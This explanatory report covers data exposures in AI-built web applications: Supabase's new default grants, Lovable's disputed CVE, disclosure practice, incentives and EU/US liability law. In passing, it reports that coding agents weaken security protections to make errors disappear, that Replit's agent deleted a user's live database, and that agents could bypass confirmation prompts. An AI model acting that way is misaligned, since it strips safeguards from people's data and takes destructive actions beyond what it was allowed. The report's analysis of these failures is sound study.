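The evidence for the May step is good. On June 10, Supabase changed the tools that developers run on their own computers to match "the new cloud default", according to a record on Coveralls (2026), a service that tracks software tests.

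It is less clear whether the October step happened on time. Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026) confirmed the date ten days beforehand. On November 1, Abbi Labs' *Supabase RLS policy checker (free, runs in your browser)* (2026) described the change as already in force, though this may have been based on the schedule. But in mid-November, Supabase's *Securing your API* still listed the old automatic grants as the default for existing projects. Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes* (2026), which runs to November 13, includes no notice that Supabase had completed or postponed the step.

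The guide may have been out of date, but Supabase has missed a similar date before. In January it planned to stop enabling GraphQL, a second way to query the database, on new projects within about three weeks, but in April it announced the date as May 18. Owners should check the setting in their own projects rather than assume it changed on October 30.

### What the change prevents

The new default helps most with tables that the browser never needs. In an invented example, developers create 1,000 tables. Browser code uses 800 of them, and 10% of those have missing or faulty rules. The other 200 are internal, for things like logs, and 20% of those have missing or faulty rules because nobody expected a visitor to reach them. The number of exposed tables then depends on what agents do with the new setting:

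| Situation | Exposed tables the browser uses | Exposed internal tables | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old default | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| New default, agents grant access only where the browser needs it | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| The same, and the extra step leads agents to fix half of the faulty rules | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| New default, agents grant access to every table | 80 | 40 | 120 |

Grants can also let users add data without letting them read it. A waiting-list form only needs permission to add an email address. If Moltbook had granted only that permission on its waiting list, strangers could not have read the addresses, even with row-level security off. However, the sample code in Supabase's announcement grants signed-in users all four permissions and relies on a row-level rule to limit them. An agent that copies the grants but writes a weaker rule will still expose the data.

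The error message for a missing grant creates another risk. It gives the exact grant needed to make the request work, which Supabase presents as a way for agents to correct their own mistakes. But the suggested fix does not include row-level security. Although Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, row-level security and the access rules as a unit, an agent that follows only the error message will recreate the old exposure. Deng and colleagues found that agents already weaken protections to make errors go away.

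An agent can grant access, turn on row-level security and still write a rule that lets every signed-in user read every record, as happened with Chat & Ask AI on Firebase.

Supabase's guide also describes a gap in functions, the small programs stored in the database that browser code can call. Everyone can still call new functions unless the owner changes another setting, and row-level security does not apply to them. Some functions run with their creator's permissions instead of the caller's, so a carelessly written one can return records that the caller could not read directly.

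The change also leaves existing tables as they were. The announcement led the developer Perufitlife to check a project that supposedly had row-level security everywhere. *I scanned my own Supabase project and found 17 tables* reports that anyone could read 17 tables with the publishable key. The new default would not have restricted access to any of them.

Developers often keep a database's design in files and let a tool write the migration, the set of changes that makes the live database match them. Supabase's previous tool could skip changes to access rules and grants, so correct rules in the files could be missing from the live database. *Declarative Schemas 2.0 with pg-delta* (Valleteau and Xie, 2026) describes a new version that includes these changes in migrations. New projects that use Supabase's command-line tool get this version automatically, but existing projects have to opt in.

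### Earlier changes of default

Amazon made a similar change to S3, its file-storage service, in April 2023. It began blocking public access on all new buckets, the containers that hold a customer's files. Amazon's web console already did this, so the change mainly affected buckets that programs created. Supabase's automatic row-level security has the same gap that Amazon closed, because it covers only tables created in Supabase's dashboard.

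The S3 block is stronger than Supabase's new default because it overrides rules that would make files public. Someone who writes a bad rule must also turn off the block before strangers can read the files. With Supabase, one bad rule can expose data once the grant is in place. Amazon also left existing buckets unchanged. Outsiders cannot easily measure the block's effect on new buckets because they have no complete list of buckets and don't know when customers created them.

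MongoDB, a database program, is a less encouraging example. Older versions accepted connections from any network without requiring a password. From 2014 the official Linux packages accepted only local connections by default, and the other packages did the same from late 2017. Yet in December 2015 John Matherly, the founder of the search engine Shodan, counted at least 35,000 open MongoDB databases, over 5,000 more than in July. Many ran newer versions, so he concluded that their owners had changed the safer default. In early 2017 attackers wiped tens of thousands of open databases and demanded ransoms.

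The safer default may still have helped, because more people may have been using MongoDB and Matherly's total might have grown faster without the change. But his counts also show the limits of a default that blocks something people need. An owner whose website ran on a different machine had to allow outside connections, and there was still no password to keep strangers out. Supabase's users are in a similar position, since most applications that use the Data API need access to at least some tables.

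Supabase's GraphQL change is unusual because it also applied to older projects. According to *Breaking Change* (2026), Supabase would turn off GraphQL in existing projects that were more than 30 days old and had received no GraphQL requests. A host could use the same method to close old tables that no browser code reads, without waiting for owners to reply to an email.

But Supabase then accidentally disabled GraphQL on some projects that had used it recently, and apologized. Usage records can also make it look as if an application needs a table when only a thief or a security scanner reads it every week.

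### Checking that a rule exists and that it is right

Since April 2025, Lovable has let owners scan their applications for security problems before publishing. Palmer objected that the first version of the scan checked only whether a table had an access rule, not whether the rule was correct. Lovable also began warning users who shared a key in the chat. In a statement quoted in *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* by Superblocks, which sells a competing product, Lovable said it had become much better at building secure applications but was "not yet where we want to be". Lovable now also offers a deeper scan, but only on its paid plans.

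In the shop example, where Ana and Ben each have a message in the same table, a scan can ask several different questions:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is row-level security on? | A table with no row-level protection | A rule that lets everyone read everything |
| Does any rule look too broad? | A rule that applies to every visitor or every user | A narrow-looking rule that compares the wrong fields |
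| Can Ben read or change Ana's message? | Any rule that lets Ben do so | Tables and actions that the test leaves out |

Supabase says its Security Advisors look for tables without row-level security, overly broad access rules and exposed sensitive columns, and that owners receive a weekly summary. Abbi Labs' checker also reads the rules, so it can find ones that let strangers change records. An outside scan can safely test only whether strangers can read records.

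The third check is the most useful, but somebody has to decide what the correct result is. A message between Ana and the shop should be private, while a review she wrote might be public. Supabase planned a tool for testing access rules in 2026, and SparkPulse, a site that tracks software products, lists a preview of such a tool in Supabase's dashboard.

An app builder could make such tests easier by creating two test accounts and showing the owner what each can see. Most people can tell whether a stranger should see customers' phone numbers, even if they have never heard of row-level security. The builder could also run the test on a copy of the application, where it is safe to try changing and deleting records.

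Crissy Field found email addresses on thousands of Lovable sites even though Lovable already had a scan. This shows that offering a scan is not enough to keep exposed applications offline. The scan's failure rate can't be calculated from this finding, because some of the addresses were public on purpose and some sites may be older than the scan.

In November 2026 Lovable's head of security proposed suspending seriously exposed applications after notifying their owners. Suspension could stop leaks from abandoned applications, which safer defaults and scans before publication do not protect. It would also require less certainty than automatic repair, because Lovable could suspend only obvious cases, such as exposed passport numbers, and restore an application if its owner objected.

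A week's notice before suspension gives a small business time to fix its booking system, but it also gives strangers another week to copy the bookings. Suspension has to cut off the database as well as the website, because anyone who has already copied the publishable key from the page can keep using it after the page disappears. Some Lovable projects use a database in the customer's own Supabase account, and Lovable may not be able to close it.

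### What safer settings cost

A new default breaks instructions that relied on the old one. Firerun expects the most trouble from setup scripts and templates that people wrote years ago, when new tables needed no grant. Tutorials and the AI models that learned from them have the same problem. Supabase offers instructions that teach agents to include grants, but they only help if someone installs them. Firerun still considers a visible failure better than a silent exposure, which is right for a new feature under test, but the owner of a shop that stops taking orders because of an automatic update may disagree.

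To limit the disruption, Supabase scheduled two emails to the owners and administrators of every active project before the May step and two more before the October one. But warnings can also create support work. One user who received the notice could not tell whether it affected their project, according to a thread on Supabase's site.

Owners can also undo the change. Supabase's announcement includes instructions for owners whose applications break under the new setting. These restore the automatic grants for future tables and grant access to all existing tables in the public schema. Supabase advises owners to close any private tables again afterwards, but someone in a hurry to get a website working could easily skip that step and end up with more open tables than before. Restoring access only to the tables that were causing errors would be safer.

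Another Supabase change addresses agents acting on the wrong database. In earlier versions of its command-line tool, some commands could reach a live database by default. Since version 3, released on November 2, 2026, database commands use the database on the developer's own computer unless the developer specifies a live project, and any change to a live project requires confirmation. This could prevent accidents like the deletion by Replit's agent. But scripts can confirm in advance, so the protection is weak if an agent routinely does the same.

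Hiding information from attackers also hinders researchers. Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026), a February notice separate from the one about GraphQL, announced a plan to stop giving holders of the older publishable key a full list of a project's tables that spring. Without the list, attackers have to guess table names, but so do people trying to count and report exposures. An open table remains readable to anyone who guesses its name.

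### How to tell whether the defaults work

Scanning every Supabase site again would be a poor test of the new default, because many of the tables would predate it. A better test would compare projects created shortly before and shortly after May 30. AI models and building habits change less over a few weeks than over a year, so a sudden fall in exposures would probably be due to the default. The gradual rollout makes this comparison less precise for outsiders, but Supabase presumably knows which setting each project started with.

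The study should count private tables that a stranger can read or change, including after registering for a free account. Counting tables without grants would only confirm that the setting works as Supabase designed it. To have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the exposure rate from 12% to 8%, as in the second row of the invented example, researchers would need about 900 tables from each period, each from a different project.

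Crissy Field's data might allow a rough first comparison, since the period Cornelißen gives for it includes May 30. The firm could compare Lovable sites that first appeared before that date with those that first appeared after it. But the archive may not record a site until long after its owner created it. Lovable's own templates may also grant access automatically, in which case Supabase's default would do little for Lovable's customers.

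Supabase could settle some of this by publishing how many projects went back to the old setting and how often someone grants access to a table without turning on row-level security. Lovable could report how many of the serious problems its scan finds remain when the owner publishes the app.

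## Who pays for a leak and who could prevent it

Safer defaults and checks before publication create support work for hosting companies and can drive customers away. Most of the benefit goes to people whose records stay private, many of whom have no dealings with those companies. How willing a company is to make these changes therefore depends partly on how much of a leak's cost it has to bear.

### Why insecure software sells

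The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. In one of his examples, when an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

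Anderson concluded that problems are likely when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers if it fails. For example, the owner of a booking site is able to protect it, but the customers suffer if it fails.

Anderson also explained why companies release software before it is secure. A social network becomes more valuable as more people join, and its members find it hard to leave, so the first network to grow large may take most of the market. In many such markets, Anderson considered it rational to say "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Platform companies also need to attract developers, and strict security makes developers' work harder. He was writing about Windows, but a backend service has the same problem if its database rejects a new customer's first request and a competitor's accepts it.

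Buyers cannot easily correct this because they cannot see how secure a product is. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) described a similar problem with used cars. In Ross Anderson's version, half the cars are worth $3,000 and half are worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which are which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000, so owners of good cars refuse to sell. Once buyers realize that only bad cars are for sale, the price falls to $1,000. A founder who pays for a security review may likewise be unable to charge more for the safer product. A later paper by Anderson and Tyler Moore, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), makes this point about software developers generally.

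The comparison is weaker for vibe-coded applications, because the seller often doesn't know their quality either. Akerlof found that when buyers and sellers are equally uninformed, trade can continue at a price that reflects average quality. Careful founders can then stay in business, but they earn nothing extra for a review unless they can prove that it worked.

A company's claim that its product is secure proves little. In February 2026 the founder of AI.com, who had paid $70 million for the domain, advertised an "easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw". Willison (2026) found that visitors to the site could only reserve a username.

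### When a delay is worth the money

In an invented example, delaying a launch to secure an application would cost the founder €20,000. Without the delay, there is a 10% chance of a leak that would cost users €500,000 in total. If the delay eliminates that risk, it saves users €50,000 on average, which is €30,000 more than it costs the founder.

The founder may still lose money by waiting. If the founder has to bear a share s of the users' loss, the delay saves the founder s × €50,000. That covers the €20,000 cost only if s is at least 20,000/50,000, or 40%. The threshold changes with the assumptions:

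| Change to the example | Share of the loss the founder must bear for the delay to pay |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40% |
| The delay removes only half the risk | 80% |
| An automated check reduces the cost to €2,000 | 4% |
| The founder believes the chance of a leak is only 2% | 200%, so the founder would not delay even if liable for everything |
| Users would lose only €100,000 | 200%, because the delay costs more than it saves |

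A cheap check makes a large difference because a founder who bears even a small share of the loss then has reason to run it. Greater liability has little effect on a founder who badly underestimates the risk. In the last row, launching immediately is reasonable because the application holds little data that could hurt anyone if it leaked.

Even if the law makes the founder liable for the entire loss, the share the founder expects to pay may fall short of the 40% threshold. A company with assets of €100,000 can pay at most 20% of a €500,000 loss. Victims also have to discover where the leak came from, and someone whose phone number is on dozens of websites may never find out which one leaked it. If victims can trace only a third of such leaks, a fully liable founder with enough money to cover the loss expects to pay about 33% of it.

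If a leak would cost the founder €200,000 in lost customers or investment, the expected loss of €20,000 would justify the delay even if the founder faced no legal liability.

### What happened to the companies and founders

The best-known cases do not suggest that a leak reliably has such a cost. Meta announced on March 10, 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, less than six weeks after Wiz reported the open database. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported that Meta was also hiring Moltbook's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, and that the price was undisclosed.

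The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* observed that none of the site's security problems had been "disqualifying". Because of the leak, Moltbook went offline briefly and had to reset every agent's key, but the flaw may also have added to the site's fame. One of its most alarming posts seemed to show an agent urging others to develop a language that humans could not understand. According to The Next Web, a person had written it by exploiting the open database to post as an agent.

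Outsiders don't know what Meta paid for Moltbook, so they cannot tell whether the leak lowered the price. Meta may also have wanted the founders and their idea for a directory of agents more than the code, which it could rewrite.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, while researchers were still finding flaws in OpenClaw. He wrote on steipete.me that the project could have become a huge company but that he did not want to build one. His next goal was an agent that even his mother could use, which he said would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely".

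This is a weaker test of the market than Moltbook's sale because Steinberger gave his software away, and the maintainers published and fixed many of its flaws. OpenAI also valued security enough to announce in March that it was buying Promptfoo, a company that tests agents for risks.

Lovable also had millions of users in early 2026, about a year after Palmer found open databases across its showcase.

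These cases show that a founder can have a serious leak and still sell the company or get a prominent job soon afterwards. But the products are all unusually famous, and a small company that lost its customers after a leak might never make the news, so nobody can estimate from these cases how often leaks damage a business.

### Who is best placed to prevent a leak

Four parties could prevent many of these exposures, but each has different information and control:

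| Party | What it can do | What makes this difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The application's owner | Collect less data and decide which records are private | Many owners cannot read the code or the database rules |
| The app builder | Choose private defaults, test applications and suspend dangerous ones | It may not know what the owner meant to publish |
| The backend service | Close new tables and warn about loose rules | It can see the rules but may not know what the application is for |
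| The model developer | Train models to add protections without being asked | It usually has no control over the finished application |

The builders argue that customers control their own data. A customer decides what to collect, who should see it and when to publish, and gets any income from the application. Supabase makes its customers responsible for application security, and Lovable made a similar argument when it disputed its CVE. A builder that had to pay for every customer's mistake might also raise its prices or turn away hobbyists.

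Control is useful only to people who can judge the risk. App builders attract customers by removing the need to program, so they can't reasonably expect those customers to notice a faulty database rule. Anderson criticized an earlier version of this arrangement, in which technology companies made developers' work easier by leaving security to users who were "neither able nor willing" to manage it.

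A builder can also spread the cost of a check over many applications. Suppose it hosts 1,000 applications like the one in the example, and their users' expected losses total €50 million. If every founder delays, together they spend €20 million and prevent the whole loss. If the builder spends €1 million on a test that prevents half the leaks, it saves users €25 million. The test prevents ten times as much loss per euro, but a builder that bears none of the loss has little financial reason to pay for it.

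The test would still leave an expected loss of €25,000 per application, so the €20,000 delay would remain worthwhile, though only just. It makes sense for builders to handle problems that recur across applications and for owners to make decisions that depend on their own data. For example, the builder can check whether strangers can read a table of phone numbers, and the owner can decide whether to allow that. An owner who knowingly publishes private numbers after a clear warning is mainly to blame, but the builder is mainly to blame if its "private" setting lets anyone register, as one of Base44's did.

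Model developers are harder to hold responsible for a particular leak. Experiments by Deng and colleagues suggest that models could apply more of the security rules they have learned. But whether a flaw appears also depends on the user's request and the agent program, and many projects keep no record of which model wrote the faulty code.

Pricing complicates the division further. Lovable once limited free users to public projects and still reserves its deeper security scan for paying customers. Anderson described how companies restrict a basic product so that customers will buy a better one, and quoted an economist who explained roofless third-class railway carriages this way in 1849. Lovable may charge for the deeper scan simply because it presumably costs more to run. However, the people whose records are in a free application did not choose the plan, and the owner who did may have little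 to lose from a leak.

### What the law covers in December 2026

**Data-protection law** comes closest to covering an ordinary leak. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever decides why and how personal data is used must protect it appropriately. Companies that process the data on their behalf, such as database hosts, must also secure it. Fines for inadequate security can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and fines for breaching the law's basic principles can be twice as high. Victims can separately claim compensation, including for distress.

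The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, which would cover a family's private recipe app. A hobbyist who collects strangers' email addresses on a public website probably does not qualify for the exemption. Publishing open-source code does not by itself make someone responsible for the data that others process with it, but anyone who runs that code on personal data has to follow the law.

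**The Cyber Resilience Act** sets security requirements for digital products in the EU. These products include apps and computer programs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The act's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents took effect on September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The law as adopted in 2024 schedules the main product duties, including secure default settings, for December 11, 2027.

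The act covers a hosted service only if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer is responsible for the service's design. This would include the server behind many phone apps, but generally not a website that people open in a browser. Many applications made with Lovable or Base44 may therefore fall outside the act. It also excludes non-commercial hobby projects and open-source software, although organizations that support open-source software for commercial use have some lighter duties.

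**The new Product Liability Directive** lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products released after December 9, 2026, through each country's own law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new rules in Germany cover apps, software and AI systems and allow consumers to claim for data loss.

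The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. A leak does not count as "data loss" under the directive, and a privacy violation alone gives no claim, though the victim can still rely on the GDPR. If a stalker used a leaked address to find and injure someone, the victim might have a claim under the directive, and the stalker's part in the injury would not reduce the company's liability.

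Even an accident like the one with Replit's agent would probably not qualify. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes, and Lemkin's database contained business contacts. He was also able to restore the data, and a victim who recovers data for free has not necessarily suffered a financial loss.

The directive could matter more for agents with access to private files, since a stranger who takes control of one could delete someone's family photographs. A security vulnerability can make a product defective, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability with a warning or a contract term. The victim does not need a contract with the manufacturer, according to heise online's *Software providers beware*. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

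The European Union directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Its developer counts as the manufacturer, which presumably includes someone who has an AI write an application and supplies it commercially. A free application can still be commercial. The backend provider could be liable for a defective component, but if the owner chose the wrong rule, a victim might struggle to show that the database was defective. It is less clear whether a model developer would be liable for insecure code that its model wrote, because the directive treats "mere source code" as information, not a product.

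The directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software. Someone harmed by a free copy of OpenClaw might therefore have no claim against its maintainers, but a customer harmed by a paid service based on OpenClaw could have a claim against the company selling it.

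Applications already on the market stay under the old liability rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Most of the applications in the 2026 scans are therefore outside the new directive for now. The directive will cover future applications, but it does not increase the share of the loss that the founder in the example bears for an ordinary leak of personal data.

**US consumer-protection law** works through cases against unfair or deceptive business practices. In November 2026 Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, was leading a multistate investigation into Meta's personal agent, Muse. According to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* (2026), the investigation followed reports that Muse might read emails and texts without permission and that shared chat links could reveal details such as bank balances. Knudsen demanded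 records from Meta and gave it 30 days to respond. The investigation has not established that Meta broke the law.

These laws can apply to a hosted service as easily as to installed software, and using open-source code gives a business no general exemption. A hobbyist who sells nothing is a less likely target. A misleading privacy label may be easier to challenge than a missing database rule, because the company has told customers something untrue.

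| Law | Status on December 5, 2026 | Hosted services | Hobbyists | Open-source software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | In force | Covered | Exempt for personal or household use | Covers those who use it to process personal data |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force, main duties scheduled for December 2027 | Covered as part of some products | Outside if non-commercial | Outside if non-commercial, with lighter duties for some supporting organizations |
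| Product Liability Directive | Applies to products released after December 9 | Covered | Outside if non-commercial | Outside if non-commercial |
| US consumer-protection law | In force | Covered | Unlikely target without a business | No general exemption for businesses |

### Insurance and requirements from buyers

Insurance could help when founders cannot afford to pay victims. If the founder in the example were liable for the whole loss and had to buy insurance, a fair premium would be about €50,000 without the security work and close to zero with it, so spending €20,000 on the work would save the founder money. But such insurance covers little if the founder is not liable for users' losses.

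Insurers also have to distinguish careful customers from careless ones. Akerlof used health insurance to show how high premiums can drive away the lowest-risk customers, which leaves the insurer with worse risks and pushes premiums higher. An insurer could scan an AI-built application before setting a price, and might learn more about its security than the owner knows.

A security certificate could help buyers in the same way, but only if the tester has a reason to be strict. Anderson contrasted the US government's Orange Book scheme, in which the government tested products it would use itself, with the later Common Criteria, in which sellers paid commercial laboratories to do the testing. A seller could look for the laboratory most likely to approve its product, and Anderson found the results unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on. An app builder that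 certified its customers' applications would have a similar conflict of interest.

App stores already control access to many phone users, but a store listing is poor evidence that an app's database is secure. The exposed databases that MrBruh found belonged to popular Android apps, and Chat & Ask AI was a phone app too.

According to the European Parliament's summary, the Product Liability Directive gives an online platform some responsibility if the way it presents a product would lead an average consumer to think the product came from the platform or a seller under its control. Even then, the platform can avoid liability by promptly identifying a responsible company in the EU. An app store therefore has a stronger reason to check who its sellers are than to test their databases. Web applications that people open directly in a browser do not go through an app store.

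Large business customers can demand more protection than other users. Seven months before Lovable made new projects private by default on every plan, it stopped enterprise customers from making new projects public, presumably because companies wanted to prevent employees from publishing internal work by mistake.

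## How flaws are reported, recorded and announced

A large customer can question a supplier about security before signing a contract, but everyone else depends on someone finding flaws, reporting them to a person who can fix them, and telling the people affected.

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to do this. It developed around software that one company makes and its customers install:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and gathers just enough evidence to prove it.
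2. The researcher reports it privately to the company, often with a date for publication.
3. The company confirms the flaw and writes a fix.
4. The company releases the fix and the researcher publishes the details, often with a CVE so that customers know which versions to replace.

AI-built applications complicate this process from the second step on. Someone who built a booking site over a weekend may have no address for security reports, and may mistake an email about database rules for a scam. If a scan finds the same mistake on thousands of sites, whoever ran it has to contact thousands of owners. When the fix is ready, the people whose records leaked have no update to install.

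Long disclosure deadlines also make less sense for exposed databases. Vendors of installed software need time to write and test a patch, and secrecy protects their customers in the meantime. Securing an exposed database may only require changing a setting, and strangers can find it with the same scan the researcher used. Moltbook closed its tables in under three hours, so several weeks is a generous deadline when personal data is readable.

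Sometimes even the application's owner cannot fix a flaw. In July 2026, CERT Coordination Center's *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction via Over-Fetching* (2026) warned that a logged-in user could retrieve full user records from any application built with Adalo, a service for building apps without code, whatever settings its developer had chosen. The flaw affected more than a million applications, and their developers could not prevent the exposure or fix it. A public warning at least lets those developers stop collecting sensitive data while they wait for Adalo to fix the flaw.

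### How Lovable's flaw got a CVE

The best-documented dispute over an app builder's responsibility is about CVE-2025-48757, which followed the 2025 scan of Lovable's showcase. Palmer gives this timeline:

| Date (2025) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March 20 | Palmer posts on X about Linkable, and Lovable denies that there is a problem |
| March 21 | He emails Lovable about the same problem on 170 sites |
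| March 24 | Lovable confirms that it received the email |
| April 14 | After another engineer posts about the flaw publicly, Palmer sends a formal notice to Lovable and Supabase with a 45-day deadline |
| April 24 | Lovable releases its first security scan |
| May 24 | Palmer finds that strangers can still read and change Linkable's data |
| May 29 | Palmer publishes his findings |

Lovable had 69 days from the first email, but Palmer says it never sent a substantive reply or warned its users. Palmer had posted about Linkable a day before he emailed the company, so he did not begin with coordinated disclosure. Lovable later deleted its replies on X. Palmer's email told Lovable that he worked for Replit, a competitor.

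The record gives the flaw a severity of 9.3. Under the CVSS formula, this comes from a score of 3.9 for how easy the attack is and 4.7 for the damage it can do. The formula adds the two, multiplies the sum by 1.08 because the flaw affects something beyond the faulty component, and rounds up:

1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

Palmer's April notice had rated the flaw as letting strangers read data but not change it, which would give a score of 8.6. Neither score depends on how many sites were open or what their databases held, so a site with ten invented customers would get the same severity as one with 10,000 real ones.

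### What the labels mean

*CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), labels it "Disputed" and "Exclusively Hosted Service". NVD has not scored its severity, so the 9.3 score comes only from MITRE, the nonprofit that issued the CVE.

"Disputed" means that one party disagrees that the problem is a vulnerability, according to lmodel's *Enum*, a copy of the technical definitions. It doesn't mean that anyone has ruled against the researcher. The CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags* distinguishes disputed records from rejected ones and explains that a dispute can last indefinitely. Croatia's national CERT has an early copy of the Lovable record without the dispute note, but Intruder's CVE tracker still showed the note in December 2026.

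"Exclusively hosted service" means that the affected software exists only on a service that someone else runs. Customers normally wait for the provider to fix it, as Base44's did. VulDB's *Lovable up to 2025-04-15 Database Row-Level Security Policy authorization* therefore says that "users are not responsible for maintaining vulnerability countermeasures." Lovable objects that its customers are responsible. An application owner who trusted VulDB's sentence could leave a database open while waiting for a fix that Lovable did not think it had to make.

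The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) partly supports both sides, although this version took effect in August 2026 and does not apply retroactively. Organizations that issue CVEs should generally treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes that an authorized user makes to those defaults. Lovable's argument is therefore strongest where a customer knowingly opened a table. It is weaker where the customer asked for an application and Lovable's agent created the table without rules, because the customer never changed anything.

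In his first email, Palmer said he suspected that many customers did not understand row-level security and that Lovable generated insecure requests when they connected a badly configured database. A customer could have prevented this, but Lovable was much better placed to notice that it kept happening.

### What a CVE can do for a hosted product

A CVE gives everyone the same name for a problem, which makes it harder for a company to treat each report as an isolated complaint. It also preserves the company's objection, because the CVE Program's rules require a disputed record to include an explanation. The same rules forbid issuers from refusing an identifier just because the product runs in the cloud.

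A company can compare its list of installed programs and versions with published CVEs, but hosted applications have no version number that their users can check. The CVE record for Lovable covers it "through 2025-04-15", the day after Palmer's formal notice, but he found the same problem on Linkable more than five weeks later. The record lists the status of later versions as unknown, so the date doesn't mark a fix.

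One identifier also covers all the affected sites without listing them. The CVE Program's rules call for a separate identifier for each known vulnerable product when several products misuse a component they could have used safely. A strict reading might require an identifier for every leaking site. That would fill the catalog with small, little-known applications and still not warn their users.

Tools that predict attacks may also miss this kind of flaw. On October 4, 2026, the forecasting system EPSS estimated about a 0.8% chance that someone would exploit CVE-2025-48757 in the next 30 days, according to the copy of the record in the GCVE vulnerability database. Palmer's notice had already cited a case in which someone retrieved private data. EPSS is trained partly on attacks that security equipment detects, and a stranger reading an open table can look much like an ordinary visitor.

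### The support ticket that Lovable closed

The teaching application in which Taimur Khan found 16 flaws in February 2026 had more than 100,000 views on Lovable's Discover page, according to Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable*. Khan rated six of the flaws critical. Besides reading the records of more than 18,000 users, a visitor who had not logged in could delete accounts, change credit balances, send bulk emails and reach students' grades, TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands* reported. (Despite the headline, Khan reported vulnerabilities, not malware.)

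Khan said that Lovable closed his support ticket. Lovable's head of security told The Register that the company received a proper disclosure report only on the evening of February 26 and acted within minutes. Both accounts could be true if the support desk did not recognize the ticket as a security report. A researcher cannot know how a company routes its tickets, so the company is responsible for getting security reports to the right team.

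Lovable also replied that every project includes a free security scan before publication and that owners decide whether to follow the scan's recommendations. It said this owner had not followed them, some of the project's code did not come from Lovable, and Lovable did not host the vulnerable database. The owner was therefore at least partly responsible. But the reply does not explain why Lovable was promoting the application, when it could have required projects to pass the scan before featuring them.

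A dedicated channel doesn't guarantee a better result. Lovable's April exposure lasted for weeks after a report had reached its program on HackerOne.

### Telling thousands of owners

Researchers who scan many sites have either emailed the site owners or contacted the platform. The emails sent in the two Firebase scans led to few repairs. Palmer sent his list of problems to Lovable and Supabase, but he does not report that Lovable warned the owners.

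RedAccess contacted dozens of owners, who confirmed that their applications were leaking data. Many thanked the researchers and took the application down, according to *Vibe coding crisis about 5000 AI generated apps expose data online*, index.vn's retelling of WIRED's report. RedAccess got a much better response than the mass emails did, perhaps because it chose serious cases and wrote to a small number of people. Contacting owners also helps settle whether the data is real or invented, a doubt that researcher Joel Margolis raised in the same article.

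Notifying site owners individually does not scale well. Crissy Field found readable email addresses on 7,403 Lovable sites, in 10,560 tables according to Cornelißen. If finding each site's owner and writing a message took ten minutes, warning them all would take more than 1,200 hours. At the repair rates from the two Firebase scans, about 3% and 24%, roughly 200 to 1,800 sites would be repaired. Part of the effort would be wasted because some of the addresses are public on purpose.

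Lovable has an account, and presumably an email address, for every application's owner. It could rerun the researchers' test, discard obvious false alarms and put a warning where the owner edits the application. Reporting to the platform is therefore the better first step for a large scan, as long as the researcher includes the sites' addresses. Lovable and Base44 said RedAccess had left these out. The researcher still needs to set a deadline in case the platform does nothing.

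### Whether to name the application

Naming a leaking application lets its users stop adding data and puts pressure on the owner, but it also directs attackers to the application. Secrecy offers limited protection because attackers can scan for open databases themselves, though news coverage that names the application can attract people who would never have run a scan.

Journalists and researchers have made different choices about naming leaking apps. 404 Media's *App for quitting porn leaked users masturbation habits* withheld the app's name because its developer had not fixed the leak. The data was intimate, and many of the users were minors. TechRadar's *Welcome to the 'AI slop' security crisis* reports that Firehound published a searchable list of leaking iPhone apps with redacted samples of their data.

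If the records could lead to blackmail or stalking, it seems right to withhold the application's name until the database is closed to the public. Keeping the name secret after that mostly protects the owner, unless the owner has told the users directly. If the owner never responds, the platform should take the application offline before anyone publishes its name, because a warning cannot remove data that users have already entered.

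### When AI writes the reports

AI tools have made it easy to write plausible vulnerability reports, including wrong ones. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wanted to remove the incentive to send poorly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them. He wrote that the share of reports that were correct had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. This means the maintainers went from reading fewer than seven reports for each correct one to reading more than 20.

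Ending payments removes one motive for reporting flaws, but it can also drive away skilled researchers who need the income. It may not greatly reduce the number of reports a famous project receives. OpenClaw offered no payment and still received more than 1,300 reports in under four months.

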